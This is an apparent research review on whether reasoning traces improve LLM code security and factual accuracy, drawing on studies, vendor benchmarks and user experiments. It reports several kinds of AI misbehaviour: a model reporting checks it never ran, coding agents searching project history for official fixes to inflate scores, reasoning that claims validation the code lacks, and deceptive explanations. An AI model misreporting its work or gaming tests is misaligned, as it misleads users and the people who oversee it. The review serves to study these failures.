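Repairs can also break a program. On SecCodeBench, the share of programs that did not work rose from 9.2% to 24.1% for Qwen3.6 and from 2.3% to 17.7% for Gemma 4. Many of these programs called functions that did not exist in the installed version of a library.

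False alarms did less damage inside the reasoning trace than after the final answer. To test this, Han and colleagues wrote deliberately bad rules for 15 tasks that the models already solved securely. In a sample of runs with a false alarm inside the trace, the model rejected it as mistaken 45% of the time and checked the suggested fix against its plan 38% of the time. When the alarm came after the final answer, the model accepted it 75% of the time and often rewrote correct code.

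### Training models to look for flaws

A scanner can warn only about flaws it can detect. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to look for flaws themselves, even when the user does not mention security.

Researchers started with a large collection of ordinary Python exercises and had a language model select 1,327 whose solutions might contain a vulnerability. DeepSeek-R1 then solved each exercise using a prompt that told it to list the CWEs that might apply, draft the code, and revise the draft against the list. Finally, the researchers trained other models to produce the same reasoning traces and programs from the task description alone.

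In one example, the task is to write a function that returns a welcome message containing a user's name, for display on a web page. QwQ-32B inserted the name unchanged, so an attacker could enter code as their name and visitors' browsers would run it. When the prompt included a reminder to write secure code, the model removed the spaces around the name, which does not stop the attack. After training, it identified the risk unprompted and converted the special characters into harmless text.

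The next table gives QwQ-32B's results on CWEval. The first column is the share of traces that contain a general security word, and the second is the share that contain a term for the specific weakness the task tests.

| | Security word | Relevant weakness | Insecure share of working code | Correct-and-secure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 45.5% | 14.5% | 42.5% | 48.2% |
| General security reminder | 67.7% | 21.7% | 33.9% | 54.1% |
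| Special prompt | 99.8% | 39.5% | 22.4% | 60.7% |
| After training, ordinary prompt | 100.0% | 51.8% | 12.5% | 62.2% |

The other three models also improved. On BaxBench, the share of working code that was insecure fell from 35–48% to 14–21%. The correct-and-secure rate rose much less there, by 1.6 to 3.6 percentage points, because the models could rarely build a working application.

Training also reduced the share of programs that worked. The two rates for QwQ-32B imply that about 84% of its CWEval programs worked before training and about 71% afterwards. All four models lost between 5 and 13 points on this measure. The number of working but insecure programs fell by much more, from about 36 to 9 per 100 tasks for QwQ-32B. A developer would probably welcome the overall change, but some of the apparent security gain comes from programs that no longer work.

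Wang and colleagues conclude that better security reasoning goes with more secure code. The table supports this, but it doesn't show that the words in the trace made the code secure. Training changed both the traces and the programs, and either could have improved without the other. The word list is also broad enough to include "validation", "escape" and "encode", which may appear in reasoning that isn't about attacks.

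One of their other models, a 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill, is a counterexample. A general security reminder raised the share of its traces that mentioned security from 55.1% to 71.1%, and the traces named the relevant weakness more often. But the share of its working code that was insecure rose slightly, from 36.6% to 37.4%, and the share of its code that was both correct and secure fell by five percentage points.

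A comparison of training data gives stronger evidence that the content of the trace matters. In one version, the special prompt told DeepSeek-R1 which weaknesses each exercise involved. QwQ-32B wrote its most secure code when its own prompt included this information. But training it on traces produced with this information worked much worse than training it on traces in which DeepSeek-R1 had to find the weaknesses itself. This is probably because the first set of traces skipped the search for weaknesses, so QwQ-32B did not learn to search.

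A model can also carry out such a search without a long reasoning trace. In *SCGAgent*, Saul, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a non-reasoning model in a fixed sequence of steps. The model drafted a program, predicted which weaknesses might apply, and revised the code to follow one written security guideline at a time. Its correct-and-secure rate on CWEval rose from 61% to 76%. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 67%, or 75% with a security reminder. The sequence did not work well with reasoning models, apparently because they wrote worse tests for checking the revised code.

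### Checks that appear only in the reasoning

A user who reads that a model plans to validate some input may assume that the code does so. In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on four small code models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The models wrote C++ functions for 166 sections of public requirements documents, such as those for a password manager and a web store. For each function, the model wrote a few short reasoning steps before the code. The researchers ran every section with both a general prompt and one that asked for secure code.

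| | General prompt | Secure prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps about security | 7.1% | 18.1% |
| Functions containing a check | 22.9% | 39.2% |
| Functions with no check, when the reasoning mentions one | 66.5% | 50.1% |
| Functions left empty or trivial | 27.8% | 28.5% |

The secure prompt increased the security content of the reasoning by a factor of about 2.5 and the share of functions with a check by a factor of about 1.7. The reasoning therefore changed more than the code, though this comparison is loose because the first figure counts steps and the second counts functions. Even with the secure prompt, the researchers' test could detect no check in half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned one.

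In one case, a model had to write a function that validates a website's HTML. Its reasoning described parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, and named two libraries for doing this. The function contained only comments and the line `return true`, so it would have approved any page.

Security reasoning increased by about the same amount for requirements that involved security (9.8 points) as for other requirements (11.2 points), and the steps referred to specific pieces of code less often than before. The increase looks more like a general response to the word "secure" than an analysis of each function's risks.

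The study by Mahmud and colleagues has limited relevance to reasoning models. The reasoning steps were a short explanation that the models were prompted to write, not a long native trace. Only one of the four models was trained for long reasoning, and the researchers did not analyse its native trace. Their measures also rely on matching words and code patterns. In a sample of steps that two people labelled by hand, the automatic measure missed more than half of those they considered security-related. The researchers did not run security tests, and most of the files did not compile.

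### Following and editing false claims

False claims can develop in a trace in a similar way to flawed code. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with questions about RFCs, the public documents that define how the internet's protocols work. These documents gave the researchers a fixed reference for checking each claim.

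Of 863 questions that contained false statements, the model consistently gave a hallucinated answer to 484 (56%) and consistently rejected the false statements in only 92 (11%).

In the traces that ended in hallucinated answers, the model accepted 26% of the planted errors, corrected 29% and rejected 45%. But each trace also contained about five false claims that came from the model itself. In some cases, the model recognized a planted error and then invented other facts that made the question's premise seem right. Gpt-oss-20b invented support in the same way in the "maybe in 2005" trace.

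On questions without planted errors, the model also reconsidered its claims more often when it was wrong, with an average of 9.3 explicit reflections in traces that ended in a hallucination and 4.4 in traces that ended in a correct answer. The traces that ended in a hallucination were only 37% longer, so length alone does not explain the difference.

Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection strengthens false claims. Their counts are consistent with this, but unfamiliar questions could produce both more reflection and more errors, since a model probably reconsiders its answer less when the question is familiar.

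#### Correcting a step

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of a single step by editing the traces and letting the model continue. They made the edits at three points. They added correct information to traces that had led to a wrong answer, and a false claim to traces that had led to a correct one.

The model accepted 71.8% of the edits, but only 22.5% reversed a hallucination. Earlier edits affected the subsequent reasoning more than later edits did. Yu and colleagues point out that the two percentages come from different sets of cases. Dividing one by the other therefore does not give the chance of a correct answer after the model accepts an edit.

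Lu and colleagues show one trace in which the added information led the model to drop a false claim, but another false claim remained and the answer was still wrong. In another trace, it led the model to correct a second error as well and reach the right answer. When false claims were added to correct traces, the model sometimes carried them into the final answer and sometimes dropped them along the way.

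Fixing one step is often not enough, because later steps may already have used its wrong result. In a calculation discussed by Yu and colleagues, a trace gives 29 as the remainder when 1,024 is divided by 33. The correct remainder is 1. The trace also gives three more wrong remainders and uses them in later multiplications. Correcting only the first remainder or only the final number would leave wrong remainders in the calculation.

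In code, by contrast, warnings inside the trace led to secure, working programs in most runs. This may be partly because the models already knew how to avoid common vulnerabilities, whereas they may have had no knowledge with which to judge a correction to an obscure protocol detail. Lu and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The interventions also differed, since the security warnings were explicit instructions to fix a specific line, while the factual edits changed a step in the reasoning.

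Correcting a false claim also requires a way to detect it. Lu and colleagues tested seven automatic methods on their traces, and five were close to chance or worse at separating hallucinations from correct answers. The best method sampled many answers to the same question and measured how much their meanings varied. It relies on the same idea as the experiments in which models compared independent attempts. It was right 79% of the time, but it could take two hours for an input of about 1,000 tokens and can miss an error that the model repeats consistently.

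#### Training a model to state its doubts

Another approach is to train the model to mark doubtful claims before it writes the answer. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to list the claims it might make and to give each a confidence between 0 and 1. The system then leaves out claims below a chosen threshold and writes the answer from the rest.

The training first teaches the model to match its confidence to the evidence. The researchers check each claim against search results and have another model revise the stated confidence without changing the claims. The model learns to prefer the revised version. A later stage of reinforcement learning uses this reward for an answer in the required format:

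reward = Σ (z_k − ε)

Here z_k is 1 if claim k is true and 0 if it is false, and ε is a fixed amount subtracted from the reward for each claim. With ε = 0.6, a true claim adds 0.4 points and a false one subtracts 0.6, so a claim improves the expected reward only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. The penalty for wrong answers in the scoring rule described earlier creates the same kind of incentive.

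On a set of biography questions, 65.9% of the trained model's claims were true, compared with 45.7% before training. The reward for precision and relevance developed by Chen and colleagues gave 47.1%. Liu and Wang describe the difference between the two methods as a 39.9% improvement, a relative figure that corresponds to about 19 percentage points. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the trained model lists its own claims, while an automated tool extracts them from the other models' answers.

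The model's stated confidence is still a weak guide to whether a claim is true. On FactBench, another set of prompts for long answers, a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The method also worked on Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, raising the share of true claims on FactBench from 53.2% to 80.4%. On biographies, however, only 24.6% of that model's claims were true even after training.

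Liu and Wang also tried to train for accuracy and honest confidence with a single reward. The resulting model assigned confidence above 0.9 to about 95% of its claims. As more of its claims became true during training, it could easily score well by being highly confident in everything. A phrase like "fairly sure" in a trace may therefore reflect what training rewarded more than how likely the claim is to be true.

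### What a trace can prove

A trace is text that the model generated, and a sentence in it may have had no influence on the answer. Yu and colleagues distinguish between whether the answer agrees with the trace, which a reader can check by comparing the two, and whether a step in the trace caused the answer, which a researcher can test only by changing the step and observing the effect.

The trace about web addresses proves that the model wrote down the two dangerous characters before it drafted a check that omitted them. But the model might have delivered the same draft without its mistaken review, so the trace doesn't establish that the review led it to deliver the flawed code.

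Han and colleagues' experiment with warnings is better evidence about causes, because the same models did the same tasks with and without the warnings. The large difference in results shows that the warnings changed the code. But a warning gives the model information and an instruction that it would not otherwise have had. The experiment therefore shows that models can often repair a flaw once they are told about it, but it does not show that they would find the flaw by reasoning for longer.

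Two experiments described earlier changed the trace without adding information. Gekhman and colleagues replaced a model's trace with a repeated phrase, and the model kept part of the gain in recall. Huang and colleagues cut traces in half without significantly reducing the number of working programs. Both results suggest that a model may not need much of what it writes in a trace.

A similar experiment could test whether security reasoning affects the code. Researchers could delete the sentence about `#` and `?`, let the model continue from that point many times, and compare how often the programs are secure with and without the sentence. If the rates were the same, the sentence would have no measurable effect on the code, even if it looked relevant.

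A failed edit is harder to interpret. If a model gives the same wrong answer after a researcher corrects one step, that step may have been irrelevant, or the model may have repeated the error elsewhere. The model may also treat inserted text differently from its own.

The absence of a statement from the trace also proves little. In the study by Mahmud and colleagues, among functions written with the secure prompt, 16.7% of those whose reasoning did not mention a check contained one anyway. The absence of a statement from a summary of the trace proves even less, since the summary may have left it out.

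People can also disagree about what a trace contains. Yu and colleagues had two members of their laboratory independently label 48 full traces. The two agreed only moderately well on whether a step rested on an unsupported premise (Cohen's kappa of 0.65), but better on whether later steps reused an error (0.86).

Training can change how much a trace reveals. Yu and colleagues cite research in which a penalty for long traces removed clues that an outside monitor could use, with little loss of accuracy. If a developer trained a model this way, a shorter trace with fewer signs of trouble would not be evidence of safer code or fewer false claims.

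## Audits and comparisons of released models

Companies and researchers also test released models side by side, and these audits cover newer models than most of the experiments above. On average, reasoning models write somewhat more secure code than other models in these tests. The best models of 2026 have a far lower ratio of wrong to right answers than the best models of 2025. But the models differ in data, size and training as well as reasoning, so these comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

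### Veracode's tests of code

Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, has published test results for more than 100 models since July 2025. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the method. In each of 80 tasks, a model completes a function from a comment that describes what it should do. A programmer could write each function securely or insecurely, and the prompt does not mention security. Veracode's own static analyser then checks the code for one of four weaknesses:

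- SQL injection (CWE-89), where a user's input can change a database query.
- Weak cryptography (CWE-327), where the program relies on an algorithm that attackers can break.
- Cross-site scripting (CWE-80), where a web page displays a user's text unchanged and another visitor's browser may run it as code.
- Log injection (CWE-117), where the program copies a user's text into its log. A username that contains a line break could then forge a log entry.

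Each combination of weakness and programming language (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) has five tasks. Veracode reports a "security pass rate", which differs from both rates defined earlier for code. Veracode checks that the code has valid syntax but does not test whether it works.

In July 2026, reasoning models averaged 56% and other models 51%, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). The models ran without agents or extra tools. Veracode's press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), suggests that reasoning works as "a form of internal code review".

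The average score improved from 56% in July to 62% in October 2026, when Veracode (2026) tested 18 models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol led with 73%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72%, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite came last with 44%. Averages by language ranged from 31% for Java to 64% for Python.

The 56% for reasoning models and the 56% for July as a whole must come from different sets of models, because otherwise the models without reasoning would have pulled the overall average below 56%. The July average probably covers only the 11 new models in that round, and the comparison of reasoning with other models probably covers a larger pool that includes older ones.

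#### Results by type of weakness

Most models avoid two of the four weaknesses but introduce the other two. ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks* gives the 2025 figures in this table, and the rest come from Veracode.

| Security pass rate | 2025 | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 85.6% | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 80.4% | 82% | 83% | 84% |
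| Cross-site scripting | 13.5% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12.0% | 13% | 12% | 13% |

Veracode attributes October's gain mainly to cross-site scripting. The figures in the table can't show this directly. Each weakness accounts for a quarter of the tasks, so a three-point rise in one adds less than one point to the average, which rose by six. The four October figures also average 50.5%, well below 62%.

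Both puzzles disappear if the rates in the table cover every model tested so far. If 100 earlier models averaged 15% on cross-site scripting and 18 new ones raised the average to 18%, the new models must have averaged about 35%, which would account for most of the improvement. This is only an estimate, because Veracode does not publish the average for new models.

The leading models' scores support the same reading. A model that avoided every SQL and cryptography flaw but failed the rest of the tasks would score 50%, and many models score close to that. To reach 73%, a model must also pass at least 46% of the tasks on cross-site scripting and log injection. Veracode argued in spring that current models lack the architecture to avoid these two weaknesses, because doing so requires following a user's input through the program. The leading models' scores make that hard to believe, at least for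 functions this short.

Veracode (2025) points out that a model often can't determine which variables hold untrusted data without a lot of context, which a single function may not provide. If the model writes the function as though another part of the program had already cleaned the input, the analyser will still flag the code. Some of the failures could therefore come from an unstated requirement in the task rather than from a model's inability to write the safe version.

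#### The gap between reasoning models and others

Veracode's closest comparison is between two OpenAI models from 2025. GPT-5 scored 70%, and GPT-5-chat, which does not reason, scored 52%. GPT-5 mini, a smaller reasoning model, scored 72%. Veracode concludes that reasoning offers a real advantage and recommends reasoning models to developers.

However, GPT-5 and GPT-5-chat are separate models, and their training may have differed in other ways. Veracode offers a second explanation: OpenAI probably trained its reasoning models on security material. OpenAI had reported these models' scores on exercises in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Such training could improve a model's code at any effort level.

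Sonar's experiment, which varied GPT-5's reasoning effort, found no improvement of this size. The two tests used different tasks and analysers, and Sonar's exercises gave the model few chances to write a vulnerability. Still, if reasoning alone had produced the 18-point gain, Sonar's experiment should have shown a clearer benefit.

Other developers' models did not show the same gain in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59%, Grok 4 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50%. Much of the average advantage of reasoning models may therefore come from one company's models. The age of the models is a less likely explanation, since Veracode found almost no improvement between 2025 and July 2026.

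#### Small differences and a commercial interest

If each model attempts each task once, the standard error of a 73% score on 80 tasks is about five points, so the order of the top models could easily change in another run. Veracode describes the October leaders as beating a "previous high of 68 percent", but that was the best score in the July round. GPT-5 mini had reached 72% a year earlier, as Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) acknowledges, and the difference between 72% and 73% is less than one task.

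Veracode benefits when developers believe they need a scanner. In its October announcement, it claims that a model scoring 60% is more accurate with Veracode's scanning than a model scoring 73% without it, but it gives no measurement of either arrangement. This interest does not make the pass rates wrong, but Veracode also chose the weaknesses, wrote the tasks and built the analyser that grades them. A different mix of weaknesses would change the average, which would be above 80% if the test had only SQL and cryptography tasks.

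### Tests that run the code

Tests that attack a finished program do not depend on an analyser's rules. When Vero and colleagues introduced BaxBench in 2025, the best model was o1, a reasoning model, which produced working applications for 62% of the tasks but still wrote a lot of insecure code. The exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs. All the models in that first comparison are now old.

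Endor Labs, which sells security software, published a more recent ranking of coding agents, *Agent Security League* (2026). The ranking builds on SusVibes, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. SusVibes has 200 tasks covering 77 classes of vulnerability, according to Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* (2026). The last column below assumes that Endor Labs counts a program as secure only if it also works.

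| Agent and model | Working | Secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 64% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.4% | 20.7% | 73% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.9% | 18.4% | 77% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 78% |

The two GPT-5.5 rows show the same pattern that Rawal and colleagues found with GPT-5, in which the choice of agent affected how often the code worked much more than how often it was secure. With Cursor, the model produced 22 more working programs per 100 tasks than with Codex, but fewer than two more secure ones.

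Endor Labs reports that more than 80% of model-written code introduces vulnerabilities. On the same assumption, this figure overstates the problem because it counts non-working programs as vulnerable. In the first published ranking, Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% for working code and 17.3% for secure code, so about 72% of its working programs were insecure.

The ranking of the models may be unreliable for two other reasons. Endor Labs later listed Codex with GPT-5.4 at 21.8% for secure code, with the same test date. This was a change of 4.5 points, more than the gap between first and fourth place. Some agents had searched a project's version history for the official fix, and Endor Labs added a check to detect this and correct the scores.

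These scores are far lower than Veracode's, although some of the models are the same. GPT-5.5 passed 68% of Veracode's tasks but at most 24% of these. Veracode's tasks require writing one short function, which is easier than changing a real project, and they cover only four weaknesses, two of which models usually avoid.

### What developers report about false claims

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini is probably the best-known evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. On PersonQA, an internal set of questions about public figures, the hallucination rate was 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini.

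o1, o3 and o4-mini are all reasoning models, so the comparison does not show that reasoning raised the rate of false claims. o3 did not have less knowledge than o1, since it answered 59% of the questions correctly and o1 answered 47%. OpenAI attributed o3's higher rate of false claims to its making more claims overall, both right and wrong. If the rates of correct answers and false claims are both shares of all questions, o3 attempted 92% of the questions and o1 attempted 63%. By the same calculation, 36% of o3's answers were wrong, compared with 25% of o1's, so o3 made more errors per attempt as well as more attempts. The smaller o4-mini answered 36% of the questions correctly, fewer than either.

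OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. OpenAI measured how often a new response contained any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra did substantially better on both measures, most clearly at very low reasoning settings.

If the improvement is largest when Astra reasons least, training must have changed how it answers without a long trace. Much of the gain would then come from training rather than longer reasoning. The card's account does not include whether either model could search.

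OpenAI's selection of conversations also favors newer models, because the set includes only conversations where an earlier model made a mistake. Some of those mistakes were due to chance, so even the same model would probably do better on a second attempt. OpenAI warns that error rates on these difficult cases are much higher than in ordinary use.

#### False claims about the model's own work

A reasoning model can also make false claims about what it has done, as gpt-oss-20b did when its trace mentioned checking a website. OpenAI tested for this by giving models a task that would normally need a search while the search tool was unavailable. A model failed if its final message did not acknowledge the problem. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. In a separate test on programming tasks, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, for example by reporting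 checks it had not run.

OpenAI treats these failures as deception, a stronger term than hallucination. It chose the tasks to provoke them and reports ratios in the text, so the size of the problem in ordinary use is unknown. The comparison is still useful because both models ran at maximum effort, so the effort setting cannot explain the tenfold difference between them.

#### Anthropic's models

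By contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is slightly lower. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to make deliberately false claims when an application's instructions call for them and the harm seems low. Because these claims are requested, they do not affect the closed-book result.

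*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions correctly, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran these tests without search and counted "uncertain" answers separately. Because these are different models, the improvement may come from what Mythos Preview learned in training rather than from how it reasons.

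### A ranking that counts abstentions

Developers choose different tests, so their figures are hard to compare. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, gives every model the same questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The main score is, in effect,

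net score = accuracy − hallucination rate

with both rates as percentages of all questions. A model that is right as often as it is wrong scores zero, and so does one that declines everything.

Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, but with a different denominator:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. It can look alarmingly high for a model that knows a lot, because there are few questions such a model would need to decline.

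The table shows two models from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), an update that dropped questions most models could answer. The figures for right and wrong answers for Gemini 4 Carbon and the last two figures for Claude Fable 5.1 are approximate because they are derived from the published scores.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
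| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Right, per 100 questions | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong, per 100 questions | 5 | 22 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 11% | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives nine more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also 17 more wrong ones. It has the highest accuracy in the ranking, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score and is the better choice for someone who will copy the answers without checking them. Both models ran at high or maximum effort, so models that produce long traces can still differ greatly in how often they decline to answer.

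Gemini 4 Argon does even better on the company's own hallucination measure, with 4%. Its net score is not among the top three, which means it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly and declined most of the others. In the September 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model without reasoning, had the lowest hallucination rate at 1%, probably because it declined almost every question it could not answer.

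When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that Anthropic's models ranked high because they made few wrong guesses, while OpenAI's and xAI's ranked high because they answered more questions correctly. Only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44. The best models had become much more reliable within a year, while developers kept making models that reason at length. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning models necessarily make more false claims. But reasoning may not have caused the improvement, since larger models and training to abstain could have the same effect.

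#### The few results at two effort levels

Artificial Analysis tests some models at more than one effort level, which allows comparisons within the same model. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up. In the newer version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly at its second-highest effort level and 68% at its highest.

With 6,000 questions, the standard error of a net score is about one point, so neither difference means much. Zhao and colleagues also found that accuracy stops rising after a modest amount of reasoning. But their largest increases in wrong answers came between low and high effort, and the results here compare only the highest effort levels, so they don't measure how a model does at low effort.

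The benchmark has some protection against memorized questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public questions and on a private set were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.991) and differed by 0.2 points on average. If developers had trained their models on the public questions, the public scores should have been clearly higher than the private ones.

### A ranking of document summaries

The best-known ranking of models by faithfulness to a document comes from Vectara, which sells software for building assistants that answer from a company's files. Vectara has an interest in drawing attention to invented statements because its customers worry about them. For the ranking, models summarize documents, and Vectara's grading model, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, assesses whether the source supports each summary. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers this ranking and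 AA-Omniscience together under factuality, although the two measure different abilities.

In January 2025, Vectara reported that 14.3% of DeepSeek-R1's summaries contained unsupported statements, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3. This is one of the clearer cases where a reasoning model did worse than its closest non-reasoning counterpart. It also fits R1's lower precision in the long answers that Chen and colleagues studied. But the two models also differ in training, and R1 may add more background to its summaries, some of it true.

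### Trigger words and DeepSeek-R1's code

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code more often when prompts mentioned subjects that the Chinese government restricts, such as Tibet, even though these had no bearing on the programming task. About 19% of the model's programs were vulnerable when the prompt mentioned no such subject, and about 27% were when it mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike sells security products to customers who worry about such risks.

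The model and the task stayed the same while the description of the customer changed, which is good evidence that the description affected the code. The experiment also shows that a vulnerability rate measured with neutral prompts can be lower than the rate some users get, which a ranking like Veracode's would not reveal.

CrowdStrike did not vary the length of the reasoning, so its result does not show that long reasoning caused the flaw. DeepSeek's training may have linked these subjects with refusal or with worse answers, which could affect the first token of a reply as easily as the end of a long trace. To test whether reasoning contributes, researchers could run the same prompts, with and without the sensitive words, at several trace lengths. If the eight-point gap grew with longer traces, reasoning would be part of the cause. If the gap stayed the same with an empty trace, like the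 one Jiang and colleagues used, the cause would be elsewhere in the model.

### Choosing a model and explaining its score

A developer can use a ranking to choose a model without knowing why one model beats another. For work that resembles Veracode's tasks, a model that passes 73% of them is a better choice than one that passes 44%, whether the advantage comes from reasoning, size or better training data. The choice is less clear when the models are only a few points apart or the work differs from the test.

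A score may also reflect something other than the model being tested. For *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two coding agents build the same web applications in 12 sessions and ran 33 exploit tests on the results. They left the security settings open, as an ordinary customer might. The scores depended mostly on each application's framework, because frameworks include their own protections. In AA-Omniscience, the label for Claude Fable 5 lists Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback, which suggests that a second model answered some of the questions.

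Determining whether reasoning affects a model's score requires comparing the same model with and without reasoning. The models with the longest reasoning traces are often also the largest, newest and most expensive, so reasoning models could rank higher even if their reasoning had no effect. A ranking could also hide harm from reasoning if better training data offset the false claims that reasoning added.

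The rankings would be much more informative if they included each model's results at every effort level, along with the number of reasoning tokens. Veracode's October table gives one score per model and lists no effort setting. Results for GPT-6 Sol on the same 80 tasks at low and high effort could show whether more reasoning helps it avoid log injection, where the average pass rate has barely changed since 2025.

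## Experiments with people and reports from real use

The tests and rankings described so far grade a model's output. But a wrong date or a function vulnerable to injection does harm only if someone accepts it, so the harm also depends on how well people judge that output. Longer explanations can make people more confident in an answer without helping them tell whether it is right. Few experiments have shown people reasoning traces, so it is less clear whether traces have this effect too.

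### Longer explanations and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from three models that do not reason at length. For each of 40 questions, participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the harder questions themselves, so they had to rely largely on the explanation.

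For 179 of the participants, the researchers had the models write a long explanation, a short one, or only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than with short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, which means the data were 25 times as likely if length affects confidence as if it does not.

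The extra text did not improve participants' judgment. With long explanations, they gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 54% of the time, compared with 57% when they saw no explanation. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, so they contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

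People were also much less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure". When the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Stated doubts therefore help readers if they are accurate, and Liu and Wang tried to make them accurate through training.

These explanations came after the answer and were typically no longer than about 100 words. Reasoning traces are often far longer and include visible reversals, so readers may respond to them differently.

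### Explanations that support false claims

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberately wrong explanations. The 589 participants rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, and participants could revise their ratings. About half of them also saw an explanation for each label. GPT-3, an old model, wrote the explanations when prompted to complete sentences such as "This is true because".

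A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a deceptive explanation lowered it another 0.72. Participants were harder to convince when the explanation did not logically support the label, and they believed false headlines 0.35 points less than when it did.

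Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. This may be because honest explanations often confirm what people already believe, which leaves less room for change.

The experiment began with both trivia and headlines, and one of the trivia examples is mislabeled. The preprint *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) treats the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The results above cover only headlines, so this mistake does not affect them.

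A reader can't tell whether a false explanation is deliberate, so a reference to an official list that a model invents by accident might persuade people in much the same way. But the researchers selected the best explanations and checked each one, so accidental inventions may be less convincing.

### People who read reasoning traces

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates actual traces from DeepSeek-R1. The problems came from a very difficult Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and most participants could follow the subject but not solve them. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25, and each saw something different alongside the answers.

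| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct, but in their data people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without the trace. The trace did help people recognize right answers, with a gain of about 15 points. That gain is a little over twice its standard error if the judgments are independent, but each person made several, so the true uncertainty is larger. The benefit of showing arguments on both sides is even less certain, because the seven-point fall in accepted wrong answers is only about one standard error.

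Whether people found a trace helpful may matter more than whether they saw one. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers but judged only 55.8% correctly. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. This could mean that a plausible trace makes people less careful, or that people call a trace helpful when they already agree with the answer.

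Participants were also poor judges of where an explanation came from. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer more often than any other explanation, although a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written it afterwards. They rated the real trace helpful least often.

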